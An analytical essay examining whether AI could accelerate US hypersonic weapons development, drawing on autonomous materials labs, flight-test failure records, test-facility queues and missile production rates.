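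Even after the correction, A-Lab had made 36 of 57 compounds in less than three weeks, so the robots clearly worked. The dispute was mostly about how to interpret the measurements. If a laboratory makes samples faster than it can identify them, it will also produce more wrong results in the same time.

The same laboratory has since turned to collecting data that other researchers can use. *The Precursor Genome* describes 1,035 reactions that A-Lab ran by itself, each between a pair of starting materials, with records of temperature, weight and equipment settings. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) introduces a related system that handles materials that air would spoil and uses language models to help plan the work. The paper notes that robotic laboratories are still comparatively uncommon in solid-state synthesis, which produces many ceramics.

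Complete records matter because failed experiments are easy to misread. A model trained only on successes learns nothing about the conditions that failed, but if researchers record every failure as a poor material, the model cannot distinguish a bad compound from a badly prepared sample. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of robotic laboratories, warns against both mistakes. It also shows mathematically that when two explanations predict the same results for every available experiment, repeating those experiments cannot show which is right. The laboratory then needs a different measurement, which a good reasoner could identify.

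Recent results show that AI can cut the number of attempts needed to make a material whose composition is already known. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) let language models run equipment that grows thin films of a battery material. In 18 experiments, the models found the narrow range of temperatures that gave good crystals and produced a written explanation of why temperature mattered. Sun Tao (2026) reports in *A Materials Scientist Who Dares Hand the Laboratory to AI*, an article in Chinese, that Wang Haozhe's team at Duke University asked an AI to choose settings for growing a very thin semiconductor in their own furnace. The material grew on the first attempt, though students had expected months of trials. Sun also observes that making a material once is easier than making it reliably a hundred times.

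Frontier language models can also propose compounds, but so far they have had more trouble finding ones that a laboratory could make. *Material Discovery Bench*, a test run by the start-up Discovered Materials, asked seven models for new insulating materials for computer chips. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, found an average of four per run that passed computer checks. Across all seven models, only one proposed material had a plausible route to synthesis. The company is trying to make the materials in its laboratory. The test predates the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

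None of these experiments produced a heat-resistant structural part. Part of the difficulty is the form of the sample, because A-Lab makes powders and a strength test needs a dense, solid piece of a particular shape. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) argues that robotic laboratories should make samples in the form the measuring equipment requires, so that nobody has to press or cut them afterwards. The time per experiment also varies greatly. An autonomous laboratory described in StatNano's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* (2026) searched a space of billions of possible recipes in half a day, but conventional carbon-carbon takes months to make.

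### The search for very-high-temperature ceramics

Peters and colleagues doubt that many simple ceramics for extreme heat remain undiscovered. Researchers have therefore turned to high-entropy ceramics, which mix several metals, often five, in one crystal. The disorder of the mixture can help hold it together at high temperature.

There are far too many possible mixtures to test them all in furnaces. With nine metals to choose from, there are 126 ways to pick five. If the amount of each metal can vary in steps of 5%, each set of five gives 3,876 mixtures, for a total of about 488,000. Computers can help a great deal here, and several studies in 2026 used them to narrow the field. *Synthesizability and Mechanical Properties of High-Entropy Borides* (2026) estimated which boron-based mixtures laboratories could make and how strong they would be. In November, *Machine Learning-Driven High-Throughput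 Screening of Equimolar and Non-Equimolar High-Entropy Carbides* (2026) similarly searched carbon-based mixtures, including those with unequal amounts of each metal. *Quantum spectral thermodynamics and active learning enable million-scale exploration of high-entropy ceramics* (2026) extended the search to around a million candidates.

AI that generates materials from scratch has been less impressive here. *InvDesFlow-AL* (2025) trained a generator on known ceramics for extreme heat and presented three of its outputs as novel because they were missing from the training data. But it also cites earlier studies of these three materials' properties and how to make them. The generator had learned the features of good heat-resistant ceramics, which is useful, but these examples do not show that it can find one that specialists had missed.

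Screening also cannot provide the measurements designers lack most, such as how fast a real piece of the material oxidises. Its best use may be to narrow half a million candidates to 20 promising ones for the few laboratories able to test them.

### Is manufacturing the real barrier?

Richard Grainger, a British composites engineer, thinks the emphasis on design is misplaced. In *Design Is Not the Moat for Hypersonics* (2026), he argues that engineers have had plenty of hypersonic shapes since the 1960s and suitable materials for some time, but they lack an affordable way to turn the materials into parts. Some parts spend weeks in a furnace, so a flaw found at the final inspection can delay a part by a whole season. Programmes order dozens of vehicles rather than thousands, so factories get too little practice to bring the cost down, and the high cost keeps orders small.

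Grainger has a commercial interest in this conclusion. He is co-founder and chief technology officer of HTMS Composites, which develops ceramic-matrix composites, and he recommends cheaper ways of making parts from similar materials. But independent evidence supports much of what he says. In January 2026, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked companies for faster ways to make carbon-carbon shells for hypersonic vehicles. Its programme page, *Carbon Crunch*, describes conventional manufacture as slow, arduous and hard to scale up. The programme is based on the assumption that the main limit is having to fill the material's pores with carbon repeatedly, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers approach industry to scale-up carbon composite manufacturing for hypersonic munitions*.

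His historical evidence is more mixed. Reaction Engines, a British company, built and tested a device that could cool air from over 1,000°C in a fraction of a second, but the company ran out of money in 2024. Its failure shows that a brilliant design is not enough, but manufacturing may not have been the only obstacle. Faster and cheaper engineering might have let the company reach a product before its funds ran out.

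Grainger also separates design from manufacture too sharply. Two of his own proposals, saving the most expensive ceramics for the hottest areas and moulding structures into one another to avoid joints, are design decisions. An AI given the factory's limits could look for a vehicle with slightly worse aerodynamics but far fewer parts that are hard to make, which might be worth more than another small gain in lift-to-drag ratio.

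### How AI could speed up manufacturing

Good ideas can reduce how many parts go into the furnace and how long they stay there. Grainger says you can only find out whether a part will work when it comes out of the furnace, but that is true only of the final check. For example, engineers at Johns Hopkins APL (2026) replaced the many cycles of conventional carbon-carbon manufacture with a single step. They built the equipment and made a crude first sample within three months. They later made a cylinder about 2.5 centimetres wide in a few days, whereas a commercial sample used for comparison had taken 36 weeks. The new material was at least as dense as the commercial sample and survived a supersonic jet of hot gas.

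The laboratory credits two engineers and does not mention AI in its account. One of them said the theory existed beforehand but nobody knew if the material would hold together. So the delay was partly a reasoning bottleneck, because someone had to think of the method, and partly a discovery bottleneck, because only a trial could show that it worked. An AI might propose more such methods. The largest cylinder so far is about 20 centimetres wide, and the engineers expect scaling up to be the hard part.

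Better process control could also reduce waste. According to a research proposal listed by SBIR, the US government's small-business research programme, the layers of carbon-carbon shells often separate during manufacture, so the part has to be scrapped. If a part takes 36 weeks to make and half of all attempts fail at the final inspection, for example, each good part uses an average of 72 weeks of production time. If an AI adjusted the process and raised the success rate to 90%, the average would fall to 40 weeks. If the success rate stayed the same but the AI could identify failing parts after six weeks, so that work on them stopped, the average would be 42 weeks.

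These numbers are invented, and the evidence that AI could achieve such gains comes mostly from simpler materials. The thin films made by Takahara and colleagues are far easier to grow and measure than a large part with fibres running in several directions. There seems to be room for improvement, since BDLI says aerospace manufacturers do not yet use simulation as standard practice throughout production. But an AI needs factory sensors and records to learn from, and a factory that makes a few dozen parts a year produces few examples of each fault.

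The choice of samples matters most when each one takes a long time. If a team needs six trials and has to see each result before planning the next, 36-week trials take just over four years in total. If an AI could specify all six in advance, a team with six furnaces could run them together in 36 weeks. If each trial took only a week, the team could run all six in sequence in six weeks, without any better planning.

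## What flight-test failures revealed

Laboratories can test materials and parts separately, but a flight puts the whole missile under real conditions at once. When a test fails, officials often publish an outline of the cause, so outsiders can ask whether better analysis beforehand would have prevented the failure. An AI that checked everything could save more time if more of these failures were avoidable.

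Public accounts of four American programmes describe 14 failed or aborted tests between 2010 and 2023. Two of the programmes, HTV-2 and the X-51A, flew experimental vehicles, while the other two were developing the Air-Launched Rapid Response Weapon (ARRW) and the missile that the Army and Navy share.

### HTV-2: two glides at Mach 20

DARPA built the Hypersonic Technology Vehicle 2, or HTV-2, to measure how a glider behaves in the atmosphere at speeds of up to Mach 20. On its first flight, on 22 April 2010, it flew under control at that speed, but the team lost the glider's signal after about nine minutes.

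An independent review board found that the glider had yawed, or swung its nose sideways, more than engineers had predicted. According to DARPA's *Falcon Hypersonic Technology Vehicle*, a collection of briefings and press releases, each time the flaps moved to correct a roll, they also pushed the nose sideways, which rolled the glider the other way. Eventually the flaps could no longer control the roll.

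DARPA later accepted that its extrapolations from familiar flight conditions had been inadequate, mainly because the engineers lacked measurements of the flight environment at Mach 20. Better reasoning might still have saved the glider, since the engineers knew they were extrapolating and could have left a larger margin for error.

The second flight, on 11 August 2011, showed that the engineers had learned from the first. The glider flew stably at up to Mach 20 for nearly three minutes. Then a series of jolts rolled it abruptly, and its automatic safety system brought it down in the ocean. The board concluded that the skin had probably failed. The engineers had expected it to wear away gradually, but large pieces peeled off and the gaps created strong shock waves. The glider recovered from the first disturbances, although they were more than 100 times as strong as its designers had allowed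 for.

"Only actual flight data could have revealed this to us," said Chris Schulz, the programme manager. That is the clearest official support for the discovery view in any of these cases, although DARPA had just lost two vehicles and had a reason to call the cause unforeseeable. Ground tests could not have reproduced the whole flight. Tunnel 9 in Maryland, one of the main American hypersonic wind tunnels, can hold Mach 18 for at most 15 seconds, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Today's Hypersonic Weapons Could Lead to Tomorrow's Mach 5 Airliners*. But DARPA's statement leaves open whether a different ground test could have exposed the weakness in the skin. DARPA never flew a third HTV-2, so no later flight tested the board's explanation.

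### X-51A: four scramjet flights

The Air Force began the $300 million X-51A programme in 2004 to show that a scramjet burning jet fuel could accelerate a vehicle to Mach 6 or more. Earlier scramjets had flown on hydrogen, which is harder to store and supply. A B-52 bomber released each of the four vehicles, and a rocket then accelerated the vehicle to nearly Mach 5. The scramjet started on ethylene, a gas that ignites easily, and then switched to jet fuel.

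On the X-51A's first flight, on 26 May 2010, the engine ran for 143 seconds and took the vehicle to about Mach 5, but the flight ended about 100 seconds early. According to Kaufman (2011), in *Modified X-51A Waverider ready for next hypersonic test*, team members studied the data separately for a month. They then drew up fault trees, which are diagrams of everything that could have caused an unexpected reading, and worked through 156 points on them. They concluded that hot gas had leaked through a seal between the engine and its nozzle.

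The engineers had predicted the airflow well, with calculations of drag and other aerodynamic forces within 2% of the flight measurements, but a joint failed. They already knew from wind-tunnel tests that the engine grew by about three-quarters of an inch (19 millimetres) when hot. A careful reviewer could probably have identified the seal as a risk, but knowing about the expansion would not have been enough to establish that this particular seal would leak.

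On the second flight, in June 2011, the engine failed during the switch to jet fuel. It suffered an inlet unstart, in which the shock waves that compress the incoming air move out of position and disrupt the flow into the engine. Attempts to restart it failed, and the vehicle flew into the ocean. Edwards Air Force Base said engineers were looking for the cause, but the Air Force's later summary of the programme does not give one. The first vehicle had made the same switch successfully, so the cause may have been a small difference between the vehicles or in the air they flew through.

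The third vehicle never started its scramjet. During the rocket boost on 14 August 2012, one of its fins unlocked too early, and the vehicle lost control soon after separating from the rocket. The programme manager told FlightGlobal that the vehicle and its booster had probably vibrated close to the natural frequency of the fin's lock, at which even a weak vibration can build up. He called this finding "very preliminary". Engineers have long understood resonance and can measure it by shaking a vehicle on the ground, so they might have detected the problem before the flight. However, the same type of fin had worked on both earlier flights.

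According to *X-51A Scramjet Demonstrator Program* (Rondeau and Jorris, 2013), the fourth flight, on 1 May 2013, was the only fully successful one. The engine ran for 210 seconds and the vehicle reached Mach 5.1, short of Mach 6. The engine also switched to jet fuel. Engineers had waited almost two years to see whether the switch would work again, because a fin fault had ended the third flight before they could find out.

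Rondeau and Jorris also report that part of the bomber's landing gear failed to retract just after take-off on the fourth flight. The crew had rehearsed exactly that fault, so they dealt with it and carried on. A long delay could have made them lose the flight, because the X-51A's electronics could run for only about 36 minutes before overheating and the bomber had fuel for a single launch attempt. An AI could prepare a team for many more such faults. But it would still have had few measurements to learn from, since the whole programme produced little more than nine minutes of flight data, at more than $30 million a minute.

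### ARRW: failures before the glide

The Air Force planned to test ARRW's booster rocket three times with a simulated glider and then fly complete missiles from a B-52. It had scheduled the first launch for December 2020, but the booster did not fire in flight until May 2022.

The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), reviews weapons tests independently of the armed services and reports on the programme every year. According to DOT&E's *AGM-183A Air-Launched Rapid Response Weapon*, automatic checks in spring 2021 detected a problem with an actuator, a device that moves a fin, and prevented the missile's release. In July the bomber released a missile, but the rocket did not ignite. Reilly (2021), in *ARRW faces continued issues in third flight test*, reported that a programme official blamed an electrical fault that had stopped the ignition device from working.

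A third attempt failed in December 2021. DOT&E says low voltage triggered a fault in the missile's built-in test when the missile received power. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hypersonic ARRW Flies Successfully for Second Time, Completing Booster Tests* (2022) reports that officials blamed a loose wire for "the most recent test failure", presumably this one. A loose wire can cause low voltage, so the two explanations are compatible, but DOT&E does not mention a wire.

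Booster flights then succeeded in May and July 2022, and the first complete missile flew that December. Aviation Week called the December test the first full glide from hypersonic speed by a glider with a high lift-to-drag ratio. But sensors on the test range failed, so the Air Force could not tell whether the glider and warhead had worked at the end of the flight.

On a March 2023 flight, the protective shroud around the glider did not fully come off. One of the two small motors that should have ejected it apparently failed to fire, according to DOT&E, and the Air Force collected no data on the glide. Early analysis suggested that the next flight, in August, went as planned. Two more flights, in October 2023 and March 2024, completed the series.

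None of the public explanations for ARRW's four failures involves the airflow around the glider or its heat protection. Later flights succeeded, but DOT&E judged that there had been too few to establish the missile's accuracy or reliability with statistical confidence. Three successes in a row show with 95% confidence only that a missile works more than 37% of the time, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. An AI could combine the flight results with evidence from ground tests and simulations, but its conclusions would depend on how well those tests and simulations represented a real flight.

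### The missile shared by the Army and Navy

The first two failures of the shared missile have not been publicly explained. In October 2021 a booster carrying the glider failed, and officials called the attempt a "no test" because the glider had no chance to separate, according to the Congressional Research Service. In June 2022 the services tested the complete missile for the first time. DOT&E's *Conventional Prompt Strike (CPS)* reports that a fault in flight prevented them from collecting data on part of the planned route.

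The services next tried to fire the missile from the Army's launcher, a trailer pulled by a truck, but called off three attempts in 2023. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Scraps Purchase of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Vehicle* attributes the first cancellation, in March, to a battery failure. DOT&E's *Long Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* says the Navy found the cause but does not name it. Pre-flight checks stopped the second attempt in September. After the third, on 26 October, an Army official told Breaking Defense (2023) that engineers were still looking for the root cause. The War Zone attributed the aborted tests to the launcher, and Janes (2024) reported that they had led to an independent technical review of the launcher.

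According to DOT&E, the Army rehearsed the launch sequence on the ground in spring 2024 and reproduced the earlier faults. The missile then flew successfully in June. A test planned for that summer did not take place, and DOT&E does not say why. In December the missile flew successfully from the Army's launcher for the first time, which DefenseScoop (2024) reported was its second complete success that year. GAO records another successful flight in 2025.

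The Army could reproduce these faults on the ground, so finding them did not require a hypersonic flight. A more thorough rehearsal before March 2023, though still a physical test, might have exposed them without using up a missile, which GAO says costs nearly $50 million.

### Classifying the failures

The table gives the most likely classification of each failure. "Detectable" means good engineers could have found the mistake from existing knowledge. "Environment" means a surprise about flight conditions or how the vehicle responded to them, and "manufacture" includes faults in handling.

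| Test | What went wrong | Classification | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTV-2, April 2010 | Glider yawed more than predicted | Environment | Fairly high |
| HTV-2, August 2011 | Skin peeled off | Environment | Fairly high |
| X-51A, May 2010 | Hot gas leaked through a seal | Detectable | Moderate |
| X-51A, June 2011 | Inlet unstart | Cause not public | – |
| X-51A, August 2012 | Fin unlocked early | Detectable | Low |
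| ARRW, spring 2021 | Fin actuator problem | Cause not public | – |
| ARRW, July 2021 | Rocket did not ignite | Manufacture | Low |
| ARRW, December 2021 | Low voltage stopped the launch | Manufacture | Low |
| ARRW, March 2023 | Shroud did not come off | Manufacture | Low |
| Shared missile, October 2021 | Booster failed | Cause not public | – |
| Shared missile, June 2022 | Fault in flight | Cause not public | – |
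| Shared missile, March 2023 | Battery reportedly failed | Manufacture | Low |
| Shared missile, September 2023 | Failed pre-flight checks | Cause not public | – |
| Shared missile, October 2023 | Launch called off | Cause not public | – |

The classification of the manufacturing cases is doubtful because officials named the part that failed but not why it failed. A worker may have assembled ARRW's ignition device badly, or its designers may have overlooked a weakness that a reviewer could have found in the drawings. The X-51A failure, in which a fin unlocked, could also belong under "environment" if the vibration in flight was stronger than anyone had reason to expect.

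The timing of the failures is more certain than their causes. Six of the 14 happened before the rocket ignited, so hypersonic airflow and heating cannot have caused them. Only the two HTV-2 failures clearly resulted from flight conditions that engineers had not predicted. Three other failures after ignition have no publicly known cause. If all three also resulted from unpredicted flight conditions, the total would be five.

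### Gaps in the record

Fourteen tests from four programmes in one country are too few to estimate how often each kind of failure occurs. The three aborted launches in 2023 may also have had a common cause, so they may not be independent failures. Secrecy may skew the public record, since the armed services may be more willing to disclose a dead battery than a weakness in a glider they plan to use. Official accounts can also be inconsistent. One section of the DOT&E report describes ARRW's shroud failure in March 2023, but another says that early data from that flight and the next one looked normal.

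Hindsight also makes mistakes look easier to detect than they were, as with the failed BOLT launch of 2021. Unexpected temperatures and pressures led investigators of the first X-51A flight to the seal, but a reviewer before the flight would have had thousands of other parts to consider. A fairer test would give an AI only the documents that engineers had before a launch, then compare its warnings with what happened. The outcome of that launch would have to be absent from the AI's training data.

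Flight tests also miss the problems that stop a vehicle from flying at all. The X-30 spaceplane project, for example, ended in 1994 before any flight, while its key technologies were still immature. Many of the failures in flight seem to have been ordinary ones. This is surprising because engineers find many mistakes through calculations and ground tests, so the faults that remain should be unusually hard to foresee.

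### What better checking could save

These cases support the expectation that AI will speed up development. ARRW's booster first fired 17 months later than planned, after three failures unrelated to hypersonic flight. The shared missile lost 15 months between the first aborted launch of 2023 and its successful flight in June 2024. Dark Eagle took about seven years to reach its first complete battery, so saving those 15 months would have made the programme about 1.2 times as fast. The gain might have been larger, because the services paused production while they waited for a successful flight.

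To achieve this, an AI would have to check the hardware as well as the design. It cannot find a loose wire by reading drawings, so someone has to inspect the missile or sensors have to measure it. Each warning the AI gives then takes time to investigate. In an invented example, a missile has 10,000 details to check and five are faulty. An AI that finds four of the five but also wrongly flags 1% of the sound details will give about 104 warnings, about 100 of them false. Better reasoning could reduce the false alarms, and an AI could rank the warnings by how much damage each fault would do.

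AI could also shorten the investigation after a failure, but that is only part of the delay. After NASA lost its first X-43A in June 2001, the investigation took nine months and the return to flight another two years, according to Marshall, Corpening and Sherrill's *A Chief Engineer's View of the NASA X-43A Scramjet Flight Test*. An instant investigation would have cut the gap between flights from 34 months to 25, a speed-up of about 1.4 times. HTV-2 gives a similar figure. The review of its first flight ended after less than five months and called for no major redesign, but the second flight took place 11 months after that. An AI could have shortened some of the later work too, though parts of the investigations were physical. The experts who studied HTV-2's second flight, for example, had to run more ground tests.

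Both clear surprises about flight conditions came from HTV-2, a research vehicle that flew at speeds where engineers had few measurements. The weapons that followed relied more on earlier work. The shared missile's glider has a decades-old shape, and ARRW drew on DARPA's Tactical Boost Glide programme, which grew out of the research that followed HTV-2. Their public failures may look so ordinary partly because earlier flights had already revealed some of the surprises. An AI might therefore prevent many failures by checking a familiar design, but a radically new glider proposed by an AI would face more of the risks that HTV-2 did.

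## Test facilities, flight rates and production

Even a team that made no mistakes would have to wait for a wind tunnel, empty airspace and a test missile. How long it waited would depend on how many facilities exist, how many flights the test ranges can handle and how quickly factories build missiles.

### The queue for ground tests

*Closing the Hypersonic Testing Loop*, a rebuilding.tech policy memo that argues for building more test facilities, lists roughly 40 US ground facilities suitable for hypersonic development, including wind tunnels, heated chambers and test tracks. No more than five arcjets, which heat air with an electric arc and blow it over samples of heat shield, are in operation. People in the industry say that nearly every suitable wind tunnel is booked for the next year or longer. If a design needs three rounds of tunnel tests with a year's wait for each, it will spend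 three years waiting, however quickly engineers alter the model between rounds. They can book later rounds in advance, but only if they can guess what they will want to test.

Old equipment adds to the delay. The DoD Inspector General (2022) found that staff at the Air Force's Arnold complex in Tennessee, the country's largest group of aerospace test facilities, often have to order custom-made replacements for parts that are no longer made, and some take up to six months to arrive. Arnold also had no single system for recording the test requests it could not meet, so it could not predict demand accurately. Its commander agreed to set one up. The year-long wait is therefore based on users' reports rather than official statistics, and rebuilding.tech recommends that the Pentagon survey waiting times.

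Demand for testing has kept growing. The Pentagon is running 70 hypersonic programmes and its wind tunnels are reaching capacity, according to *Cassowary Vex Mission Success* (Bistarkey, 2026), an article from the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the US military. Aerospace America reported that in 2025 Texas A&M University opened a half-kilometre test range and HY-SET, a Texas start-up, began selling time in a chamber that tests materials in burning acetylene. Large upgrades take longer. In 2022 the Inspector General expected a set of high-priority improvements at Arnold to take six years.

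### How often hypersonic vehicles fly

The X-15 rocket plane flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968, or about 20 times a year. Rebuilding.tech wrongly puts nearly 200 tests in 1959 alone, which makes the later decline look ten times as steep as it was. By its account, American hypersonic flights had fallen to little more than one a quarter before the Pentagon planned to increase the rate from five a year to more than 50. Even 20 flights a year is a high baseline for comparison, because the X-15 could land and fly again, and not all of its flights were hypersonic.

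The plan depends on the Multi-Service Advanced Capability Hypersonics Test Bed (MACH-TB). George Rumford, director of the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center, told Congress in *Statement of Mr. George J. Rumford* (2025) that a missile programme would often first try a new outer shell on a complete missile, and might manage only one such test a year. Because a failure could delay the programme by many months, engineers made the shell thicker and heavier than necessary, which reduced range and manoeuvrability. A low flight rate can therefore worsen a weapon's performance as well as delay it. MACH-TB instead tests parts and materials on commercial rockets first, where a failure is much less serious.

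A team led by the defence company Kratos won a five-year, $1.45 billion contract for the second phase in January 2025. Officials want this contract and others to raise the rate to 50 flights a year, according to Ryan in *Pentagon Expands Hypersonic Testbed*. If the Kratos contract alone paid for 50 flights a year, each would cost about $6 million, a small fraction of the price of a complete missile.

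Public accounts of individual flights give a minimum for how many the United States has flown since the start of 2025:

| Vehicle | What it is | Flights, January 2025 to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Talon-A | Reusable test aircraft | At least 10 |
| HASTE | Commercial rocket that carries experiments | At least 2 |
| Shared Army and Navy missile | Complete weapon | At least 2 |
| HACM | Complete weapon | At least 1 |

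Stratolaunch made most of these flights. Its Talon-A first flew at hypersonic speed in December 2024 and had completed more than ten hypersonic flights by August 2026, Aerospace Testing International reported. These were for commercial customers as well as MACH-TB. The shared missile flew in April 2025 and, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Budget Unveils Hypersonic Goals, Blocks Transparency*, again on 26 March 2026.

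The minimum of 15 flights in 22 months is about eight a year. The true figure is higher. Space Daily's *Rocket Lab to Conduct Hypersonic Test Flight Under MACH-TB 2.0 Program* reports that Rocket Lab, which makes HASTE, had other launches scheduled for 2025 and 2026, including a classified one. But unless dozens of flights went unannounced, the United States is still far from 50 a year and has probably not returned to the X-15's rate.

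Rebuilding.tech also repeats a common claim that China tests hypersonic systems 20 times as often as the United States. The memo names no source for the figure in its text, and gives neither the number of Chinese tests nor the years covered. Twenty times the recent American rate of about five flights a year would be 100 Chinese flights a year, but the figure would be only 20 if the comparison is with a period when the United States flew once a year. The claim is too vague to show how much faster China develops missiles.

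### Ranges and HACM's lost flights

A long-range test needs a corridor clear of people, ships and aircraft, somewhere for the missile to land and sensors along the way. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the Pentagon's test office found that shortages of all three repeatedly disrupted ARRW's schedule. The Pentagon has relied on a line of instrument ships for flights over the ocean, and these take days to get into position. Its SkyRange project is converting Global Hawk and Reaper drones to do the same job. The Pentagon also wants corridors over land, so that engineers can watch the last part of a flight under realistic conditions.

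The shortage helps explain why the US Air Force is testing its Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile (HACM) in Australia. GAO named limited range availability as a problem for hypersonic programmes in general, and TWZ considers it the main reason for using Australian aircraft in the tests. Australia's Woomera range covers about 47,000 square miles (122,000 square kilometres), according to *Australia’s Hypersonic Missile Testing Push Accelerates On Multiple Fronts* (Newdick, 2026).

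The Air Force gave Raytheon a $985 million contract for HACM in 2022. Delays in finalising the design left time for only five of the seven planned flights within the five-year fast-track limit, according to DefenseScoop's *GAO*, an account of the auditors' July 2026 assessment. To save time, the programme was testing parts while still completing the design, at the risk that a failed part would force a redesign.

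The first flight was also delayed. The Air Force planned it for autumn 2025, already a year late, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *HACM Flight Tests Expected in Fiscal ’26 After Yearlong Delay*. The first known release became public only in October 2026. In December an Australian minister confirmed that the two air forces had recently tested a hypersonic cruise missile, which Newdick thinks was probably HACM. Neither government has published the results.

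Programme officials had told GAO that the schedule had "effectively zero margin", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines*. They consider at least the first three flights critical for deciding whether to buy the missile in the fiscal year ending in September 2027. Fewer flights also provide weaker evidence of reliability. Seven successes in seven flights would show with 95% confidence that a missile works more than 65% of the time, while five in five would show only that it works more than 55% of the time. An AI that finished the design earlier might have let the Air Force keep all seven flights, though GAO's findings do not establish whether analysis or a lack of parts delayed the design.

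### Building the missiles

Factory capacity limits how quickly a finished design can be fielded. In July 2026 GAO reported that the production line for the shared Army and Navy missile could make at most six or seven a year, against a goal of 12. The Army plans to buy 48 and the Navy 224, though the Navy's figure comes from modelling and may change. Building all 272 would take about 42 years at the current rate and almost 23 years at 12 a year. A better glider design would not make these missiles arrive any sooner.

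They are also getting more expensive. The Navy had planned on nearly $50 million each, but an April 2026 estimate was $63 million to $71 million. Officials said the final price depends partly on how efficiently the contractor, Lockheed Martin, builds them and whether yearly funding is steady.

Slow production also holds back testing, since each flight uses about two months' output. Officials told GAO that funding cuts had left them without some of the planned test missiles, which could have filled the gaps after earlier tests went wrong. The Navy has postponed its first launch from a destroyer from 2025 to 2027. Submarine tests will need a new type of submarine and an underwater launch facility, which the Navy expects in fiscal years 2029 and 2030.

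Much of the difficulty is labour, because each missile takes far more days of hands-on work than the Navy expected. Lockheed has increased its production staff from about 60 to 80, but some experienced workers have moved to its other programmes or left the company. Orders have also risen and fallen, so workers have not always done the same jobs from one batch to the next, which makes it harder to learn from experience. Lockheed told DefenseScoop that it was improving its manufacturing processes.

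### Delays that AI could shorten

AI could reduce the demand for tunnel time by helping engineers choose more informative tests, and a small reduction can have a large effect on a queue. In the simplest model, the average wait is

W = ρs/(1 − ρ)

where s is the average length of a test and ρ is the share of time the tunnel is busy. With two-week tests, a tunnel that is busy 95% of the time has an average wait of 38 weeks. If engineers could do without about a tenth of those tests, the tunnel would be busy 85% of the time and the wait would fall to about 11 weeks. Real tunnels take bookings, so the formula is only a guide. It also works in reverse. An AI that helped 70 programmes produce designs worth testing could send more models to the same tunnels and lengthen the queue.

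Better analysis can also make existing facilities easier to share. Programmes tend to stay with one wind tunnel to keep their results consistent, even if another is free. A Pentagon project called HyperCorr will use measurements from MACH-TB flights to calibrate different tunnels against one another, so that programmes can move between them. Rebuilding.tech describes another avoidable delay, in which companies facing long and uncertain waits apply to several flight ranges at once and each range does its own review. An AI that coordinated bookings could remove much of that duplication if the ranges agreed to share their schedules.

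AI already helps with data analysis. Staff often take weeks to check and synchronise the data from a test, and Rumford told Congress that AI was creating opportunities to cut this to hours. The benefit depends on how often a programme flies. Saving three weeks hardly matters if the next flight is a year away, but a team that flies every six weeks and spends three of them checking data could fly about twice as often.

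Preparing the safety analysis for a flight can take months. Software could do many of the calculations faster. More precise calculations could also shrink the area that has to be cleared, which might make existing ranges usable for more flights. Officials would still have to approve the analysis, and they would want evidence that the new method was at least as safe as the old one.

In the missile factory, an AI could rewrite the confusing work instructions in days and help inspectors find missing parts or expired glue. It could also shorten the year that new workers spend in training. Suppose a quarter of the 80 workers leave each year, so that 20 are in training at any time. If AI guidance cut training to three months, only five would be in training, and the number working independently would rise from 60 to 75. If labour were the only limit, output would rise by a quarter, from six or seven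 missiles a year to about eight.

Good recommendations are not always adopted, however. The Army spent about $6 million on a consultant who recommended ways to reach 12 missiles a year. Lockheed has adopted several of the recommendations, but Navy officials told GAO that they did not necessarily accept the study's overall findings. They also said that the contract limits their power to make Lockheed change its methods. Recommendations from an AI would meet the same disagreement and be subject to the same contract.

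Removing other limits requires construction. Rebuilding.tech calls for a second hypersonic test track at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico, repairs to the test site on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, and more arcjets and quiet tunnels. AI could help design these facilities and might find cheaper ways to build them. Until these are finished, better scheduling can only make fuller use of existing facilities.

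### Could AI expand industry itself?

Forethought bases its case for rapid progress mainly on the growth of AI research. It also expects AI to expand physical industry, including factories and their workforce, in three stages, though later and more slowly than it expands research.

In the first, AI directs human workers. It watches each person through cameras and microphones and gives immediate advice, while better planning improves whole companies. Forethought estimates that individual workers could become about twice as productive and organisations three times as productive. If AI also took over office work, the manual workforce might double as office workers moved into manual jobs. Together, these changes would raise physical output about tenfold, perhaps within a few years.

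In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots and factories. To estimate how fast this could happen, Forethought starts with 2022, when US manufacturers produced about half as much value as their buildings and machines were worth. If all that output had been new buildings and machines, the stock would have doubled in roughly two years. Forethought expects AI management to shorten this to about a year, and further improvements to shorten it again. The third stage is far more speculative and involves microscopic machines that copy themselves in days or weeks.

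The first stage fits the missile factory well, because better direction could solve its problems with unclear instructions, missing parts and inexperienced workers. A tenfold gain would mean about 65 missiles a year. But the factory's suppliers would have to expand just as much, and better direction cannot shorten the time a heat-resistant part spends in a furnace. The estimate is also based on the gap between average and top performers across many industries, so it is a poor guide to one unusual production line.

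Before robots could add much test capacity in the second stage, someone would have to develop robots that can do skilled manual work reliably, then build the factories, power supplies and mines needed to make them in large numbers. If the number of robots doubled every year, it would grow eightfold in three years and about a thousandfold in ten, but the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. A government in a hurry could assign robots to missile facilities first, but new test ranges would also need land, airspace and the consent of people living nearby.

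The argument therefore affects long forecasts more than short ones. A programme that started soon after very capable AI arrived would mostly have to use existing tunnels and ranges, while one that started ten years later might not have to.

### More flights without advanced AI

Private companies have already begun to make flight tests cheaper and more frequent. Stratolaunch's Talon-A flights in December 2024 and March 2025 were the first flights of a reusable US hypersonic test vehicle since the X-15 programme ended in 1968, according to the Department of Defense. The company now has two of the vehicles and two carrier aircraft. In February 2026 it announced a $90.8 million contract for MACH-TB flights (ASDNews, *Stratolaunch Announces $90.8M Contract Award under MACH-TB 2*, 2026).

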